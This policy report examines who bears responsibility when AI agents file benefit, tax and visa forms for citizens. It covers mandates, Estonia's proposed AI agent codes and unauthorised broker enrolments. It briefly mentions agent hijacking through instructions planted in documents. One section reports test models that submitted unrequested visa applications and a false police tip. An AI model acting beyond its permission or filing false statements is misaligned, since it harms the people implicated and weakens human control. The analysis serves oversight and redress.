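# Accountability and redress when AI agents deal with the state for citizens

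## How AI agents deal with government for people, and what goes wrong

An AI agent is software that carries out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. It is built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People have begun to use agents to claim benefits, complete tax returns, apply for permits and appeal against government decisions. A *filing* is any submission of this kind that someone sends to a ministry, tax office, benefit office or council, and the *public body* is the office that receives it. The *citizen* is the person the agent acts for, whatever their nationality or residence status. The *provider* is the company, charity or public body that offers the agent to the citizen, whether it built the language model itself or bought access to another developer's.

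Errors in filings tend to last. A benefit office that receives too low a figure for someone's wages will pay too much each month until somebody notices. It may then try to recover the *overpayment*, the amount paid above what the law allowed, and may add a *penalty*, which usually requires carelessness or intent. The person named on the claim is normally liable for both. When software chose the figure, it is much less clear who should bear the loss or how the citizen can get *redress*, meaning correction, repayment, compensation or some other remedy.

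### The stages of a filing

People want help with government paperwork because it is laborious. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) follows earlier research in public administration and sorts this work into three kinds of cost. Learning costs come from finding out what the rules are and whether one qualifies. Compliance costs come from forms, supporting documents, confusing websites and deadlines. Psychological costs come from explaining one's case again to each new official and waiting without news. The paper matches each cost with something an agent can do, and the resulting list gives a fair picture of how a filing runs when an agent handles most of it.

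The agent first gathers facts such as income, rent, who lives in the household and when any of these changed. It gets them from the citizen's answers and from payslips, bank statements and letters. The model receives all of this as text, or as images that it converts to text, and some of it may be out of date or even written to manipulate the model. The US standards institute NIST has identified a technique called agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions inside a legitimate document so that an agent follows them, according to Huxiu's *America.gov与政务智能体的重大考验* (2026), a Chinese republication of an article by Ron Schmelzer.

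An agent can look up official guidance on the rules and give it to the model along with the citizen's details. Without that lookup, the model relies on what it learned in training, which may include last year's thresholds. Official sources help, but they don't prevent every error. Huxiu reports that accuracy rose from 76% to 90% in the pilot of GOV.UK Chat, an experimental chatbot for the British government's website. Some answers were still wrong even though they drew on authoritative government information.

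The agent then fills in the form, which means reducing a person's complicated circumstances to single values for boxes marked "monthly earnings" or "partner". This step can introduce mistakes even if every source document is correct.

Approval can mean very different things. One citizen reads each line before agreeing, another taps a button under a three-line summary, and a third gave a general permission months ago and sees nothing. A *mandate* is a recorded permission stating who may act for whom, in what matters and until when. It can cover a series of filings, whereas approval of a draft covers only that draft, and a person may well have given one without the other.

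The agent submits a form either by operating the public body's website through a browser, as a person would, or by sending the data through an interface built for software. Many forms end with a declaration that the contents are true. If the agent works inside the citizen's own login, the public body may have no way to tell whether the citizen or the agent made the declaration.

The last stage, handling replies, can go on for years. The public body may ask for proof, decide the claim, or require a report whenever earnings change. An agent can check for updates, warn of deadlines and answer letters on its own, which provides much of the relief for people who dread official letters. But the citizen may then never read the letter that would have revealed a mistake.

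Small error rates matter more in a chain like this than in a single answer. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent got each of the six stages right 90% of the time and that errors at different stages were independent. It would complete a filing without any error about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Real stages are not independent, and a careful citizen at the approval stage will catch some mistakes. But a model's accuracy in a question-and-answer service is a poor guide to how often it would file correctly.

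### Whose agent it is

The same software can stand in three different relations to the citizen, and the answer to "who was responsible?" may change with them.

In the first case, the citizen uses their own agent, usually a general-purpose assistant from a technology company. The citizen chooses it, instructs it and decides how much of its work to check. The provider may not have designed the product with benefit claims in mind.

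In the second arrangement, an *intermediary* (a person or company that files for others) runs the agent. Tax preparers and brokers have long done this kind of work with people and templates. Schmitz and colleagues point to claims management companies, which submit compensation claims in bulk and keep a share of the payouts, and note that firms already advertise AI for similar work. A business paid by results has reason to file more claims and larger ones. The citizen may not know that an agent worked on the case.

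In the third, government supplies the agent. The public body, or another part of the same state, then both prepares the claim and judges it. This double role has considerable legal consequences.

All of these differ from an *automated decision*, which is a public body's decision made wholly or mainly by software. That software is often much simpler than a language model. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five types of system: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. A hand-coded system applies rules written by programmers, and the paper's standard example is benefit administration. So an agent's filing, which a language model may have filled in wrongly, may go to a program that accepts any number in the right box.

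### Where deployment stands in late 2026

Most citizens who use AI to deal with government today use it for only part of the full sequence. Schmitz and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini are for help in dealing with government. They also collected 84 cases, from 11 jurisdictions, in which officials or other credible sources linked a surge in demand for a public service to AI. In almost all of them, a language model wrote the text and a person did the rest by hand. They saw no evidence yet of agents navigating government websites by themselves. Their method would miss a good deal, since it included only surges that somebody had publicly blamed on AI, and an agent that competently files one person's claim would not cause a surge. Still, in 2026 it seems that the citizen's own assistant usually drafts the text and the citizen submits it.

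Governments have announced more than they have released. The UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, an August 2025 press release, promised trials of agents that would fill in forms, complete applications and book appointments. For someone moving house, an agent might change the address on their digital driving licence, register them with a doctor and put them on the right electoral roll. Use would be optional, and a national rollout could begin in late 2027 if each stage of testing succeeded. The pilot that followed is more modest. Anthropic, which the government selected to help build it, describes a GOV.UK assistant that begins with job seekers, gives them tailored advice, guides them through government processes and sends them to the right service. It remembers earlier conversations, and users control what it keeps. Anthropic calls the system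 agentic but does not promise that it will submit anything. A newer British project also offers guidance. The Cabinet Office's *Government's top AI engineers to help Liverpool's young people into work*, published on 20 November 2026, announces tools to steer young people in the Liverpool City Region towards jobs, apprenticeships and training.

The American portal, America.gov, opened on 29 September 2026 with Google as its technology partner, and draws on more than 29,000 official sources. Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, reported that it could answer questions about benefits, fees and deadlines, explain an uploaded letter and guide a person through an application, but could not file one. According to the site, forms, applications and renewals will be available in 2027. Huxiu reports a faster plan to let people renew passports and enrol in health insurance through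 the system before the end of 2026. According to Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026), the executive order behind the portal covers services with more than 100,000 users a year and requires sign-in through Login.gov, the federal identity service. Tax filing with the Internal Revenue Service is among the exceptions.

Australian officials have been more open about what is missing. At a conference in September 2026, Mark Sawade, chief information officer of the Australian Taxation Office, imagined people telling a personal agent in mid-July to fill out their tax return, and the agent then dealing with government's own agents. Jonathon Thorpe, deputy chief executive of Services Australia, which delivers the country's benefit payments, expected something similar. Information Age's *Can you do my tax?* (2026) reported that both said the government was still a long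 way from it. Thorpe said "we don't have the plumbing necessary for agentic identity". He also raised the problem of liability when a person sets up an agent without suitable limits and it goes wrong, asking "What's government's responsibility in that interaction?" but not offering an answer.

### Kinds of error, and who is hurt

The simplest error is a *wrong fact*, meaning a figure, date or name that does not match the citizen's circumstances. If an agent overstates someone's pay, they lose benefit they were due and may never find out. If it understates their pay, the public body overpays them and bears the loss at first. Once it starts to recover the money, the loss moves to the citizen, who has probably spent it.

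In a *wrong rule* error, the agent has the facts right but misapplies the law, for example by using an old threshold or a condition that belongs to a different benefit. An audit of New York City's MyCity project found that its chatbot gave inconsistent and inaccurate information, Huxiu reports. Like wrong facts, wrong rules can lead to overpayment or underpayment. An agent that misreads a rule for one citizen is also likely to misread it for others in the same position. Wrong rules can also prevent a claim from being filed. If the agent wrongly concludes that a parent does not qualify, no claim goes in, so the public body makes no decision that the parent could appeal.

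A *missed deadline* harms almost only the citizen, and the public body may save money. Someone who appeals late may lose the right to appeal, and someone who files a tax return late can face a penalty even if the figures are correct.

*Filing beyond the permission given* happens when a citizen asks an agent to find out about a benefit and it submits a claim, or when someone authorises it to file this year's tax return and it also amends last year's. The citizen then has a statement on record that they never meant to make. This can also harm third parties. If only one parent may receive a payment for a child, an unwanted claim in one parent's name may interrupt the other's payments. Agents can also file when there is no willing applicant. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, as Cross (2026) reported in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa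 Forms on US Gov Site*.

The last problem, and the most dangerous for the citizen, is *invented evidence*. Language models sometimes produce plausible but false text, a fault researchers call hallucination. A filing could then include a childcare receipt, medical detail or court ruling that does not exist. If the public body accepts this evidence, it pays out public money wrongly, and if an investigator checks it, the citizen has to explain what looks like fraud, which is far harder to excuse than a wrong number. The investigation also involves any doctor or employer named in the document. Schmitz and colleagues add that hallucination could produce large volumes of complex but incorrect applications. Honest applicants would then have to wait longer.

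### An example: £3,850

In an invented case, a parent earns £600 a fortnight and receives a benefit that falls by 55p for each £1 of earnings. The form asks for monthly pay, which is £1,300 (£600 × 26 fortnights ÷ 12), but the agent enters the £600 shown on the payslip.

The benefit office now calculates as though the parent earned £700 a month less than they do. Assuming the 55p reduction applies to the whole £700, the office overpays the parent £385 a month (£700 × 0.55). After ten months the overpayment is £3,850, nearly three months of the parent's wages.

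Nobody lied, and the payslip was accurate. The error arose while the agent was filling in the form, and a tired human could have made the same mistake. The parent was overpaid for ten months without knowing it and now has a debt.

Several people and organisations might be held accountable for the error. The parent knew how often the wages came, and may or may not have looked at the figure before it was submitted. The provider offered an agent that did not compare the pay period on the payslip with the one on the form. The developer of the language model, if it is a different company, supplied the component that mixed up the two periods. An intermediary, if the parent used one, took on the job of getting the claim right. The benefit office designed the form and paid for ten months without checking the figure, and if government also supplied the agent, it helped produce that figure.

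Rystrøm and colleagues describe a debate over who should be accountable when public bodies use AI: the official who relied on the output, the public body that deployed the system or the vendor that built it. In the parent's case, the citizen could also be accountable, which raises the question of *attribution*, the legal rule that treats an act done by someone or something else as a person's own. If the £600 counts as the parent's own statement, the parent may owe the whole sum and perhaps a penalty, unless the benefit office grants a *waiver*, a decision not to recover the money, for instance because the parent was not at fault. The office must also give the parent *due process*, meaning notice, reasons and a chance to be heard, either before it decides against them or soon after. The parent may not learn about the £600 until then.

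## How an agent gets permission to act, and how the state can tell

Whether the £600 counts as the parent's own statement depends partly on who sent it and with whose permission. Public bodies have long dealt with this question, because many people cannot handle their own affairs or prefer to pay someone else to do it. Governments have set up several ways for one person to act for another, all on the assumption that the representative is a human being or an organisation.

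### People who act for other people

A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the donor, authorises another, the attorney, to act for them. An ordinary one lapses if the donor loses the mental capacity to make their own decisions. People in England and Wales who want to plan for dementia or a serious accident therefore make a lasting power of attorney, which survives that loss. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, the attorney must be an adult or, for money matters only, a trust corporation (a company qualified to look after other people's property). An independent person must certify that the donor understands the document and that nobody has pressured them into signing it. The Office of the Public Guardian then registers the power, and the Court of Protection can revoke it if the attorney acts against the donor's interests.

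The benefit system has its own arrangement for claimants who never made such a document. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions can name an *appointee* for someone who cannot manage a claim because of mental incapacity or severe disability. The department first interviews the candidate, who may be a relative or represent an organisation such as a council. The appointee then signs the forms, reports changes and spends the money in the claimant's interests. If the department pays too much, it may hold the appointee responsible.

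In the United States, the Social Security Administration itself selects the *representative payee* who manages benefits on another person's behalf. It does not accept a power of attorney as authority to do this. The payee must spend the money on the beneficiary's needs, save what is left, keep records and repay anything they misuse.

An authorised representative for Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, is closer to what a citizen might want from an AI agent. Federal rules let the applicant choose the representative and limit the job to signing the application, completing the renewal form or receiving notices. The applicant must sign the designation, which lasts until the applicant cancels it or the representative withdraws. Within the agreed scope, the representative has the same responsibilities as the applicant.

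Tax authorisations are narrower. An American taxpayer uses Form 2848 to name an individual allowed to practise before the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), usually a lawyer, an accountant or an enrolled agent (a tax specialist with a federal licence). The taxpayer must list the kinds of tax and the years, and the IRS does not accept "all years". Form 8821 only lets the chosen person or company look at the taxpayer's records. In the UK, taxpayers authorise an accountant for each tax separately, and the accountant then uses their own account with HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, rather than the client's.

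Each of these forms depends on a legal person who agrees to take on duties and has something to lose. A court can remove a dishonest attorney, a beneficiary can sue a payee who stole from them, and a tax professional can lose the right to practise. An AI agent cannot accept a duty in this sense. It has no money to pay compensation and no licence to lose, and its provider may replace the model it runs on.

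Legislators could give agents legal capacity, the ability to hold rights and duties in their own name. Slides from a 2026 workshop of the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, list earlier cases in which lawyers did this for non-human entities, from the cities of ancient Rome to the limited company, which the House of Lords recognised as separate from its owner in the *Salomon* case. The presenter judged the idea impractical for AI agents, "and at the very least premature", and preferred to make existing legal persons accountable. That seems right for benefit claims. A company has capital to pay its debts and directors who act for it. If an agent had legal capacity but no assets, the benefit office could send it a demand for payment but could not recover any money from it.

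### Lending the agent a login

If a public body has no procedure for authorising an AI agent, a citizen can still give one access through their own account. Some people will type their password into the agent's settings. Others will sign in themselves and let the agent take over the browser. The second method keeps the password from the agent's provider, but the agent can still do anything the account holder could do on that site. Stan (2026), in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*, described this as handing a bot one's entire digital identity.

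In *Built for Delegation* (2026), Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, compares the agent with a human accountant. When an accountant files for a client, every system involved records that she is not the client, what the client has allowed her to do and when her authority ends. When an agent does the same work through the client's login, the systems have none of this information and, in his words, "see only you".

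Suppose the parent in the £3,850 example wanted the agent to complete one benefit claim and nothing else. Their login probably also lets the agent change the bank account for payments, answer letters or withdraw the claim. If the same login works for several services, as Login.gov does in the United States, the agent can reach those too. The parent may have told the agent to stick to the claim, but that instruction exists only in a conversation with the provider's software, so the benefit office has no copy of it and cannot enforce it.

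The permission also has no end date. It lasts until the session expires or the parent changes the password, and a parent who has forgotten about the agent won't think to end it.

The most awkward gap is that the benefit office's records would not show who chose a figure. They would show only that the parent's account submitted £600 at a certain time. A security code sent to the parent's phone would show that they were probably present when the session began, but not when the agent pressed "submit" twenty minutes later. If the parent later says that software chose the number, an investigator could not tell from the explanation alone whether it was true or the parent had typed £600 themselves. The evidence would be in the provider's records, if the provider kept them.

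The office is also worse off when it doesn't know which agent prepared a claim. If 4,000 parents used the same agent and it misread fortnightly payslips for all of them, the office would see 4,000 apparently unrelated mistakes by individuals. If each claim recorded which agent prepared it, the office could quickly find the pattern and correct the awards before the debts grew.

Existing account rules were mostly written for human helpers and fit AI agents badly. The Social Security Administration, for example, tells people that an online account is for their own exclusive use and that nobody may create one for another person, even with written permission or as that person's representative payee. It is unclear whether an account holder breaks such a rule by running software on their own computer. It would be odd if the rule let software fill in an address but not a whole claim, and it gives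 no obvious cutoff between the two.

### Delegation that a computer can check

Engineers have proposed a way to give software the accountant's position. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, adapts two standards that much of the web already uses for sign-in. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one service access to part of their account on another without revealing their password. OpenID Connect, which is built on OAuth 2.0, lets a website confirm who the person is and is used for many "sign in with" buttons.

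The proposal depends on digital signatures. A signer uses a secret key to compute a value from a document, and anyone with the matching public key can check that value. The check fails if even one character of the document has changed. South and colleagues use signed electronic statements, called tokens, for three separate facts: who the user is, which agent is acting, and what the user has allowed that agent to do. The last of these is a mandate that software can read.

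For the parent, it might work as follows. The agent has its own identifier. The parent signs in with an identity service and approves a mandate that names both of them, limits the agent to one benefit claim and expires after twelve months. When the agent contacts the benefit office, it presents the mandate and authenticates itself, using its secret key to prove that it is the agent named there. The office's computer checks the signatures, the scope, the date and whether the parent has revoked the mandate. It accepts the claim only if every check passes, and it logs both identifiers. If the parent changes their mind before the mandate expires, they can revoke it, and the next check fails. They don't need a new password, and their other helpers keep their access.

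The scope of an agent's permission is the hardest part to get right. People give instructions in ordinary language, such as "sort out my childcare money", and a language model has to infer how much that allows. South and colleagues want software to translate the instruction into a fixed list of permissions that a person can inspect and a computer can enforce, partly to limit what a hijacked agent can do. An agent hijacked through a doctored letter may try to change the parent's bank details, but the office's server will reject the change if the mandate doesn't cover bank details. The server would still accept a wrong wage figure, because the mandate allows the agent to enter wages.

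Fine-grained permissions can also be hard to manage. Ilves counts more than 191 separate permissions he can give for tax and customs reporting alone. An accountant's office can manage that many, but a tired parent will probably tick them all or accept whatever bundle the provider suggests, which in effect lets the provider write the mandate. For most citizens, the choice that matters is likely to be whether an agent may only prepare a claim or may also submit it.

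In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) review the current protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other. They write that an organisation can use these protocols to establish that an agent exists and that somebody authorised it in the technical sense. The organisation cannot, they say, establish who is legally responsible for the agent, under what legal authority it acted, or whether the person validly granted that authority. They call this the legal attribution gap.

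Blycha and colleagues propose a register in which every agent has an entry tied to at least one identified legal person. Each entry includes a machine-readable legal document, and software checks the agent's actions against that document and the law in force at the time before allowing them. The register would make it much easier for an investigator to find out whose agent it was. Turning benefit law into rules a computer can apply at the time of filing is far more ambitious, and Blycha and colleagues list testing the design in practice as one of their open questions. They also list participants who stay outside the system as one of its limits, and the parent who lends an agent their login would be such a participant.

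### Estonia's agent code

Estonia has come closest to putting a version of this into law. It started with the advantage that every resident has an eleven-digit *personal code*, which state registers, banks, pharmacies and schools all use to identify them. Estonians also routinely delegate to each other online. Parents can see their children's prescriptions, and companies give bookkeepers access to some tax functions but not others. Ilves describes each of these mandates as a link between two codes. An AI agent cannot receive a mandate because it has no code.

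On 17 June 2026, Estonian Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a proposal to create digital identities, or "AI ID codes", for AI agents. The government's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026) says people should not have to give an AI assistant access to all their rights, services and data, and should be able to limit it to viewing data, preparing a document or payment, or acting within a financial limit. Michal said it must be clear "who is ultimately responsible", but the announcement did not specify who that would be.

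Ilves, who stressed that he was writing in a personal capacity, described something more modest than the legal rights for bots that some of the press inferred from this. Under the design then in discussion, a person would request a second code in the same format as their own, held in a separate register and permanently tied to them. The working assumption was that it would begin with 9. The first digit of an Estonian personal code indicates sex and century of birth, and no living person's code begins with 9, so any official or computer could recognise a machine's code by its first digit. Mandates would attach to this second code in the usual way.

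The code would not identify a particular piece of software. Taavi Kotka, another former government chief information officer, had pointed out that one person might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions on a single day. Ilves agreed that people needed one stable machine identity to entrust to whatever software they were using. This is practical, but in the example, a log with only the second code would show only that one of the parent's agents entered £600. To show which company's product it was, the log would also need an entry for the individual agent.

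Liina Vahtras, the minister of economy and industry, then put out a draft law with 12 days for comment. By 19 October, practitioners, state bodies and lawyers had criticised it, while the other ministries had said nothing, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), a report in Деловые ведомости, an Estonian business newspaper published in Russian. When the deadline passed, no ministry had approved the draft, and only the State Chancellery, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, had done so.

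By then the plan was narrower than the first version, which would have let both people and companies register agents, with several agents for each person. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), citing the public broadcaster ERR, reports that under the narrower plan only individuals can register agents, and each can register one at first. The government would see how this worked before going further. Starting small is sensible for an untried system, but it leaves out intermediaries, such as a company that runs one agent for thousands of clients, where a single fault would do the most damage.

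The sharpest criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments to the ministry, it called the draft incomplete, contradictory and poorly prepared, warned that adopting it as written could be dangerous, and recommended that ministries withhold their approval. Arne Ansper, a development manager at the company, told ERR that registering an agent would not make it secure. The agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, both comparable to an Estonian ID card or its mobile equivalents. Ansper said overall security could fall if a user gave broad authority to an agent with weaker security than the user's own.

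Ilves had already drawn the distinction behind this objection when he explained why Estonians do not treat their personal codes as secrets: "The number is an address, not a lock." Anyone may know a person's code, because it gives no access without the card or phone and its PIN. An agent code would also be an address. Without other protection, a stranger could use the parent's agent code to pose as the parent's agent, or the parent could type a false claim by hand and blame the agent.

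Credentials are harder to secure for software than for people. Someone with an ID card keeps it in a wallet and enters the PIN when they decide to sign. An agent that reports a change of earnings while its owner is asleep needs a key it can use without them, so the key has to be stored on a computer, quite possibly the provider's. A thief who copied that key could do everything the mandate allowed without the ID card, however secure the card was.

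Still, the critics need to compare the proposal with what people will do without it. Someone who can't register an agent may well let it work inside their own session, where it has all of their rights. A less secure key that can only draft one benefit claim could be safer than that. Ansper warned about weak security combined with broad authority, so the proposal's safety depends largely on how tightly the final rules limit what people can delegate and whether public bodies enforce those limits.

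Vahtras said that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, not give AI agents identities of their own. This differs considerably from June's "digital identities for AI agents", and it should reassure anyone who feared that software would soon become a legal person. It doesn't resolve Cybernetica's concern, because people can only distinguish themselves from their machines if neither can pass for the other, which requires the agent to have the authentication that Ansper asked for.

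The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November. According to Teige's *Estonia’s Code for AI* (2026), it would amend the Public Information Act to let people register an agent code. Its stated purpose is to make clear whether a person or their AI agent performed an action, and to guarantee that the agent's actions are safe, controllable and linked to a specific person. Supporters called it a bold step and critics called it a PR trick, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026). A code could provide the link to a person, but Ansper said registration could not by itself deliver safety and control.

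After cabinet approval, a bill must pass three readings in the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, before it becomes law. Bills that parliament has not finished by the next general election, due in March 2027, lapse.

The government has also approved a change to the same Act that is separate from the agent code. It would expand the data tracker, which lets people see which state bodies have looked at their personal data. Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026) reports that the tracker covers 22 databases whose owners joined voluntarily, and that the bill would extend it to about 300. The justice and digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, said that it had already helped to uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. The tracker records the state's use of data, so it can't replace a record of what a citizen's agent has filed, but citizens would have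 similar reasons to want a readable log of those filings. A parent who saw "monthly earnings: £600" there in the first month might have stopped the overpayment at £385.

### What a mandate proves

Suppose the parent had used a well-designed system of this kind. When the overpayment is discovered, the benefit office looks up the mandate. It finds that the mandate was signed with the parent's key, covered this claim and had not expired, and that the £600 figure was submitted with the agent's key. The parent no longer has to persuade anyone that software submitted the figure. An office that required such a mandate could also reject a filing that no citizen had authorised.

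But the figure would still be wrong. Nothing in the process compares the £600 with the payslip, and the signature on a childcare receipt can be valid even if the receipt is invented. Officials might even check mandated filings less if they came to trust them more, although the mandate is no reason to do so.

The mandate also doesn't prove that the parent agreed to it freely and knowingly. It shows only that someone used the parent's key, and that could have been a partner who knew the PIN. Even if the parent signed, they may have been under pressure or too ill to understand what they were signing. The lasting power of attorney addresses this danger by requiring an independent person to talk to the donor and certify that they understand. A thirty-second online mandate has no such step, and adding one would remove much of the convenience that makes agents attractive. A compromise seems possible,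 such as a call from a human adviser before an agent gets permission to submit claims for someone already known to need help.

Even a parent who understood the mandate may never have seen or approved the £600. If the dispute reaches a tribunal, the parent can use the log to argue that they did not enter the number, and the benefit office can use the mandate to argue that the parent chose the agent and gave it the power to enter numbers. Both would be right about the facts, so the tribunal would need a legal rule to decide whether the parent owes the money.

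## Filings that no citizen authorised

The parent in the £3,850 example asked for help and got a wrong number, but AI agents and human intermediaries sometimes submit forms that nobody requested. If such a form carries a real person's name, that person has to deal with the result. In the United States, Anthropic's models submitted government forms during tests, on no citizen's behalf, and insurance brokers signed people up for health plans without asking them.

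### Twenty visa applications and a homicide tip

In May 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing used the public form on the State Department's website to apply for a non-immigrant visa, the type for tourism, study or temporary work. In August it submitted 19 more applications. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) attributes these figures to a department official, who said the department had processed none of the applications and nobody had hacked its systems.

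On the night of 18 July, during another test run, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the police webpage, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that the model asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank. The tip went to spam, and homicide investigators never received it.

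Claude had been inventing example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carrying them out. ABC News reported that Anthropic had barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive, but had not banned submitting forms altogether. A false tip to the police is arguably destructive, but the instructions left that judgement to the model.

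Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour. Some of the cases involved federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request, and judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair given the known outcomes, but they were partly due to luck. An investigator who believed the tip might have gone looking for an innocent person on that street. A visa application in a real person's name could have done lasting damage, because consular officers compare new applications with old ones and a deliberate false statement can make someone permanently ineligible. The person would have to convince an officer that they had never made the statement.

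Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, including the police tip on 28 September. It told the police on 7 October and the State Department the next day, and published its report on 9 October, more than four months after the May application. It also briefed the White House. The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access for models in testing.

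### What the White House demanded

The White House had recently set up a Super Intelligence Task Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The task force demanded that Anthropic be fully open with the public and the organisations involved, and provide "remediation services" to those organisations and "any harmed Americans". It also told all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, remedy any harm, and work with owners of the affected systems to prevent a repeat. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

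The task force said that disclosure and repair were "not optional". But as Curi and colleagues pointed out, the task force did not say how it would enforce this or what penalty a company would face for staying silent. Its statement cited a memorandum of understanding that the leading AI companies had signed in September and that President Trump had described as "morally binding". Someone harmed by a false filing might still sue the provider, but that would depend on the ordinary law of civil liability.

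The demand also doesn't say who must tell a person whose name appears on a false form, although it requires companies to inform the public and the organisations whose systems they affected. The promise of help for "harmed Americans" fits visa applications particularly badly, since the applicants are foreigners. They would have to rely on the broader instruction to remedy "any and all harm".

### Brokers who enrolled people without asking

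The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created online marketplaces where Americans can compare and buy private health insurance. Brokers help people apply at no charge, and insurers pay the brokers a commission. Most buyers have historically qualified for a tax credit towards the premium, which the government can pay to the insurer in advance. For some people the credit covers the entire premium. A broker can therefore enrol a stranger and collect the commission without the stranger getting a bill.

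The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the federal marketplace, received 73,884 complaints about unauthorised plan switches and 134,368 about unauthorised enrolments in the first half of 2024, according to a notice to brokers from the Kansas City insurer Blue KC. Some complaints may be mistaken, and people who haven't noticed a change can't complain about it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the applications themselves and found likely unauthorised changes in at least 160,000 for 2024.

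GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026) reports that some people lost access to their doctors or medicines because their new plan didn't cover them, or faced higher charges for treatment. Others had to repay tax credits because a broker had misstated their income. The credit is paid in advance, and when people file their tax return they must compare the amount paid with the amount they were due. A cap used to limit what people on lower incomes had to repay, but Congress abolished it for tax years from 2026, so a false enrolment can now lead to a larger bill.

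CMS could punish brokers in ways that have no equivalent for a language model. It suspended 200 of them between 21 June and 10 July 2024, which also stopped their commissions from marketplace enrolments (CMS, 2024). By October it had suspended 850. State insurance departments can revoke a broker's licence, as KFF Health News noted, and federal courts have sentenced people for fraudulent enrolment. CMS also cut off two private enrolment websites, Benefitalign and Inshura, while it investigated what it called "anomalous activity" (Appleby, 2024). The broker suspensions did not last, because CMS had skipped part of the fair process to which brokers are entitled. In May 2025, it told GAO that it had reinstated the 850 brokers to comply better with the procedures it was legally bound to follow.

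### Why knowing the broker was not enough

The marketplace already had many of the controls that engineers want for AI agents. Each broker had a licence number, a personal account and multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. GAO found that these controls helped keep unlicensed and unregistered people out. They also helped CMS spot suspicious behaviour, such as brokers who appeared to submit more than 800 enrolments in a day, which could mean that several people were sharing one login.

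A licensed broker with a valid login could still file for someone who had never heard of the broker. The rules required brokers to obtain and record each person's consent, but four of the organisations GAO interviewed said that brokers using the private enrolment websites generally just attested that they had consent, perhaps by ticking a box. An identifier for AI agents would have the same weakness if public bodies relied on the agent's own statement that its user had agreed.

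From July 2024, CMS blocked brokers from changing enrolments they were not already associated with. A new broker had to join a three-way call with the consumer and the marketplace's call centre. From October, CMS also blocked new applications that brokers submitted through the private sites without a verifiable Social Security number or immigration document for the consumer. Those cases required a three-way call too.

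These checks had some effect. Changes to the broker named on an enrolment fell by almost 90%. But complaints that CMS confirmed as unauthorised enrolments or switches more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. Some of the later complaints may concern earlier years, so we can't tell from them how many abuses took place after the new checks. But GAO found clear weaknesses in the checks. The call centre verified people by details such as name, address and date of birth, and people had impersonated consumers on the calls. GAO's own investigators got applications through for two fictitious people with invalid Social Security numbers.

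California, Georgia and New Mexico run their own marketplaces, where consumers approve a broker or an action by passing on a one-time passcode sent to them. California accepts a three-way call instead. Officials in two of the three states said unauthorised enrolment was not a significant problem there. The passcodes are probably part of the reason, although other differences between the state and federal marketplaces may matter too. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, accepted GAO's recommendations and is preparing to require a similar confirmation on the private enrolment sites.

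A passcode works against a dishonest broker because the broker doesn't have the consumer's phone. It would work less well against the consumer's own AI agent, because many people will let an agent read their email or text messages, and the agent could then receive the code and approve its own filing. To prevent this, the public body would have to ask for confirmation through something the agent cannot reach, such as an identity card and PIN that the citizen keeps.

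### Finding out

Neither the State Department nor the Philadelphia police appear to have known that an AI model had written to them until Anthropic said so. Anthropic found the filings by reviewing its own models' actions. The broker cases came to light through CMS's data, complaints from other brokers who had lost clients, and the victims themselves. Some victims learned at the doctor's that they had a different plan, and others first heard of their enrolment when the tax authority asked them to account for a credit they had never requested.

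Official letters should have reached these consumers much sooner. CMS sends a notice when it determines whether someone is eligible, but it told GAO that it does not otherwise notify people of new enrolments or changes to existing ones, which it considers the insurer's job. Some brokers also replaced the consumer's contact details. CMS then sent the eligibility notice only to the new address, so the consumer did not receive it.

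A public body can guard against unauthorised filings fairly cheaply. When a filing changes someone's contact details, it can write to both the old address and the new one. This matters even more when people use AI agents, because an agent may change the details by mistake or manage the inbox where the warning arrives. When a first claim is made in someone's name, the public body should probably send a paper letter, or a message to a phone number it already holds, saying what was filed, when, through whose account and how to dispute it. If it has no earlier contact details for that person, it could use those held by another part of government.

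### Showing that one never agreed

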